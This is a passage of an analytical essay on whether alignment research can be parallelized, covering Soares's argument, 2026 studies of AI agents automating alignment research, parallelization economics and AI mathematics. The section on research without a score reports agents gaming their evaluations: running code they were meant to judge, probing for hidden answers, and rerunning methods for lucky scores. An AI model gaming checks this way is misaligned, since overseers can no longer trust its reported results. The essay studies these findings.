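Soares also makes an exception for some theoretical research of the kind MIRI does, even though it might make AI more capable. He argues that its alignment progress is more serial and that the people doing it are more likely to keep dangerous results private. This is consistent with the rest of his argument, but it will persuade only readers who already expect that kind of theory to help.

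The best objection in the comments is that, although serial time is scarce, some serial work needs more capable models. For example, small image-recognition networks trained on handwritten digits learn features that people can't interpret, while the features of larger networks trained on varied photographs are mostly interpretable. Someone with only the small networks might have spent years looking for an interpretation method that couldn't work on them. On this view, researchers should ask which level of capability lets them learn the most for each year it uses up. That will sometimes justify building a stronger model, but not everything that laboratories build.

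Another commenter asked whether making AI more capable also requires serial work. If it does, researchers who do only the parallelizable parts wouldn't bring advanced AI much closer. The commenter suspected that Soares would think few serial steps were left. People who expect today's methods to reach human-level AI with more computing power would agree, so this objection has little force for them.

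A third commenter cared less about when advanced AI arrives than about the interval between people understanding roughly how it will work and its becoming strongly superhuman. The commenter guessed that each doubling of that interval might be worth 0.5% to 1% of the value of the future, and that keeping real systems close to the limit of what is technically possible might lengthen it. One reply was that people will probably build superintelligence before they understand it, so there would be no such interval. A commenter also asked why this research wouldn't bring both dates forward equally, which is a problem for anyone who wants to speed up AI now to gain time later.

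In 2026 a MIRI employee said that the institute still had a very small alignment team but mainly tried to make it more likely that there would be enough time to work out alignment. In *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, Herd and cousin_it (2026) debated which was better and persuaded each other on many points. They noted that both already receive substantial money.

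Delay also makes a bigger team and more research directions more valuable. Recruiting students takes years to produce results, as one commenter on Soares's note pointed out, and a new direction may take decades. But extra time helps with serial work only if somebody is doing that work. If the 12 theorists in the 2025 list were the only ones, a ten-year delay would add 120 person-years of theory. A funder who pays for delay should therefore also pay people to start the longest projects, and should worry if years pass and nobody has started them.

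## When the added researchers are AI systems

Soares was writing about people, who take years to train and are hard to find. Once an AI system can do research, its developer can run as many copies as the available computers allow. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an Anthropic study from April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues wrote that thousands of AI agents working in parallel could in principle compress months of human research into hours. If so, the field could grow a hundredfold without recruiting anybody, and it would matter much more whether researchers stack.

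One reason to use AI researchers is that people may not manage alone. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* argues that alignment may need a lot of work quickly, and that humans are slow and few. Wen and colleagues add that they have far more exciting directions than researchers to pursue them, which is the opposite of what Shimi believed when starting Refine. They want to give well-specified problems to agents so that people can work on vaguer and riskier ones. Agents used this way would be helpers in Soares's sense, but much cheaper than human ones.

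### Nine copies on one problem

Wen and colleagues had their agents work on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a capable model when its only teacher is a weaker one. It stands in for a future in which people have to supervise systems smarter than themselves. In the main task, one small language model taught a larger one to judge which chat replies people prefer. A method scores 0 if the student does no better than its teacher, and 1 if the student does as well as it would if trained on the correct answers. For example, if the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct answers would be right 80% of the time, a method that gets the student to 75% scores 0.75.

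Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. The copies proposed their own ideas, ran experiments, and shared findings and code.

This impressive result doesn't show how well the copies stack. Two people working eight-hour days would have spent 112 hours, so the copies worked about seven times as many hours. They could also invent new methods, while the people tuned existing ones. The copies could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which let them fit their methods to the test. On other kinds of task, their best method scored 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production systems, it made no significant difference.

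A second comparison is more relevant to Soares's claim. In the main run, each copy had a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as using tools that examine a model's internals or changing how much weight each training example gets. Another team of nine copies started without directions, soon settled on a few similar ideas, and made much less progress, although Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that they still scored almost three times the human baseline.

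Soares couldn't get human leaders to pursue the same direction, whereas the copies did so without being asked and did worse as a result. Sharing a direction is evidently not enough to make researchers stack, because they also have to divide up the work so that they don't all try the same thing. In this case, a vague hint was enough to get the copies to try different things.

The problem in the April study was also nearly ideal for parallel research, because each training run took less than two hours. The copies could try different ideas, compare results and converge on the best one many times in a week. Several commenters had recommended this strategy to Soares, and it works best when a direction shows results very quickly.

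### Five agents on each of ten failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tried a broader set of problems. They chose ten ways models misbehave, including deceiving people, agreeing with a user's mistakes, and complying with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train it out of a small open model. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one processor. The score was the share of the gap between the model's original performance and perfect performance that the method closed, averaged over several tests.

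For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. On all seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150. Still, an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a researcher.

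The agents also did better on a large model than the April method had. In an early trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours working on an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. The best result scored 65% on an automated alignment audit, close to the 72% scored by the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training.

In one of two tests of teamwork, Chen and colleagues removed the forum where the five agents read each other's results, so the agents worked on the same failure separately. The score fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. This is weak evidence that agents speed each other up, because each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs of the same setup differed by more than this drop. A team without internet access, but with a prepared literature review, scored 29.4%, higher than the team with every tool, but that gap of about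 six points is also too small to show much.

In the other, more careful test, Chen and colleagues had teams of five agents work on disguised harmful requests with no human idea, one shared human idea, or a different human idea for each agent. They ran each arrangement seven times. Neither kind of guidance helped, and the teams without any finished slightly ahead. Five different ideas broadened the search at first, but the advantage disappeared within about 20 methods, and all the teams ended up trying variations on much the same approach.

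This seems to conflict with the April result, where different starting directions helped a lot. That may be because the April copies got vague hints, while the August agents got complete proposals, which they could abandon once something else clearly worked better. Wen and colleagues also found that agents did much worse when they started from a prepared list of specific ideas. But the benefit of separating the agents is less certain than the April result suggests, because that comparison used one team of nine for each condition, and broader exploration wasn't associated with better scores across the ten failures in August.

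Neither study varied the number of agents, so they don't show whether 18 copies would have reached 0.97 in half the time, or whether three would have taken three times as long. A separate experiment from August suggests that more work can stop producing improvements. In it, 12 agents worked for a week on a model with 72 billion parameters and found their best method with 80 hours left. They submitted another 112 attempts without improving on it.

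### Research without a score

Every agent in these studies could have its work scored by a computer. Anthropic said it chose weak-to-strong supervision because the problem was "unusually well-suited to automation", and that most alignment problems are not nearly as neat.

Even a good score can be misleading. In one August experiment, agents tried to stop a model from obeying instructions hidden in the text it was processing. When they could see their score on only one test, they closed 70.9% of the gap on that test. On two related tests, the same method closed 2% of the gap on one and widened it by 11.9% on the other. Using several tests at once largely fixed this, but someone had to know that several were needed and choose them.

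Agents also cheat. In April, some copies ran the code they were supposed to judge, and some worked out the hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. In August, a monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. In most of these cases, agents had rerun the same method in the hope of a lucky score.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that the most important alignment research has no such score to optimize. The paper focuses on tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Examples include deciding whether an experiment on a weak model is evidence about a much stronger one, and deciding which research directions deserve more effort, which is most of what a research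 leader does.

They expect AI researchers to make mistakes on these tasks that people miss, even if the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone. Training rewards research that looks right to human judges, so the remaining errors will be ones that judges overlook. AI systems also make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers may not think to check for them. And copies of one model share its blind spots. Ten papers by the same model might all seem to show that its successor is safe but depend on one false assumption, much like the alignment techniques that Dung and Mai examined.

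On this argument, adding copies could make things worse. If a laboratory's staff can carefully check five papers a week and its agents write 500, the staff must either hurry or let other agents check the papers. Using agents to choose the five most important papers doesn't avoid the problem, because the staff then have to trust that choice.

*Can we safely automate alignment research?* reasonably replies that much alignment research resembles biology, physics or computer science, where people have a decent record of telling good work from bad. Wen and colleagues also needed far less time to understand and verify the agents' methods than they would have needed to think of them. Bowkis and colleagues answer that science corrects its errors by trying things again, and that a laboratory may not get another try after deploying a dangerous system. This seems right about the final decision to deploy,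 but less convincing about the thousands of experiments before it, since later experiments can safely expose many of their errors. Bowkis and colleagues also give reasons to expect that AI errors will be harder to catch than human ones, but they haven't measured whether they are.

Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, used the same distinction to recommend funding people with good research taste instead of people who carry out experiments. Africa expected AI to take over clearly specified work, such as running a planned experiment, within 6 to 12 months, and to make progress on more open-ended work inside established areas. Turning a vague worry into a precise question, and choosing which questions matter, would take longer. Three of the five research agendas Africa considered included explicit statements that the right precise questions had not been found.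 Africa guessed that AI might double the speed of this work within 18 months but wouldn't replace human judgement. In Soares's terms, AI increases the supply of helpers first, so the shortage of leaders matters more.

Institutions may also be slow. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, criticizes the idea that alignment research will speed up automatically as AI becomes more capable. It argues that structural barriers are the main bottleneck and that useful automated research depends on building institutional capacity. Some forecasters expect most alignment work to happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. If institutional capacity takes years to build, a laboratory that waits for better models before starting may be unable to use them until that period has ended.

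### How much research can proceed at once

Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that more research effort can't always produce more progress. Economists usually assume that it does, even if each addition produces less. Two teams that write the same paper produce only one paper's worth of knowledge, unlike two identical factories, which produce twice as many goods as one. And no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to test one change before they know what to change next.

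Trammell therefore adds "parallelization technology", meaning whatever lets researchers divide work, coordinate it and combine the results. Useful research effort is the smaller of the raw effort available and the effort this technology can absorb. If a laboratory can use only 100 agents productively, the 101st adds nothing until the technology improves. The agents' forum in the Anthropic studies is a simple example of such technology.

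Progress after AI automates research depends on how fast the limit rises. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as useful research effort, progress accelerates as standard models predict. If it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than technology in general, progress still explodes, but takes longer to do so. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

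AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people. A new copy can start with everything an existing copy knows, and copies can share code and records without years of training. Trammell expects this to cause a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together, but not to remove the limit. Today's copies also think too much alike, which was roughly the problem with the undirected copies in April. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

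Trammell's model is mainly about research that makes AI more capable, but it suggests that AI agents could speed up capabilities research more than alignment research. Capabilities research usually has quick, reliable feedback, which makes it easier to divide. Chen and colleagues worry for a similar reason that alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities. If both kinds of research get a million new agents and only capabilities research can use them, advanced AI arrives sooner while the serial part of alignment takes as long as before. Soares warned about the same situation in 2022, but with people instead of agents.

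Nobody has measured where the limit is. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed period, to find the group size at which additional agents start duplicating work or getting in each other's way.

### Faster and better researchers

Besides running as more copies, AI systems could speed up research by thinking faster or better than people. Either would reduce the serial work that adding people can't shorten. Suppose one of Soares's 25-year pieces consists of 20 years of thinking and five years of waiting for experiments. A researcher who thinks ten times as fast would finish it in seven years. A better researcher might finish even sooner, by choosing the right concept without spending years on the wrong ones.

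AI's record in mathematics in 2026 is the best evidence that this can happen. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers.

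Running more copies doesn't explain most of this. In October, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 it had given to an unreleased model. A single agent working from a single prompt produced almost all of these results, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put the average at about three hours of computing per result, far too little for a swarm of 10,000 agents. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, which many machines can sometimes find by dividing up a search. OpenAI could run thousands of these attempts in parallel, but each proof came from one line of reasoning that took hours instead of decades.

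One objection to Soares in 2022 was that his examples of serial work came from mathematics and theory. Theory is where AI has since saved the most time, which is a serious problem for anyone who treats serial time as fixed. Some of the AI work also looks conceptual. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer called OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems "deeply creative". Both used a construction that Sauer had applied in an earlier paper with Sabine Braun, and he was stunned to see it in either solution. Much of what people call insight is finding that an idea from one area solves a problem in another.

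But mathematicians had already stated these problems precisely, which can take work. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems, some ambiguous, and Quanta Magazine (2026) describes how Thomas Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each for a public list. Alignment researchers don't have such a list. They still disagree about what a solution would have to prove, and proving the wrong statement wouldn't make anyone safer.

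MIRI's 2013 essay described problems moving from philosophy to mathematics to engineering. AI has made the mathematical stage much faster, and the Anthropic studies show that it can do some of the engineering. There is much less evidence on whether AI can help with the step from philosophy to mathematics, which is where Soares thinks alignment is stuck. If finding the right question takes 15 years of a 25-year piece of research, an AI that answers questions instantly still leaves a 15-year wait, unless it can also help find the question.
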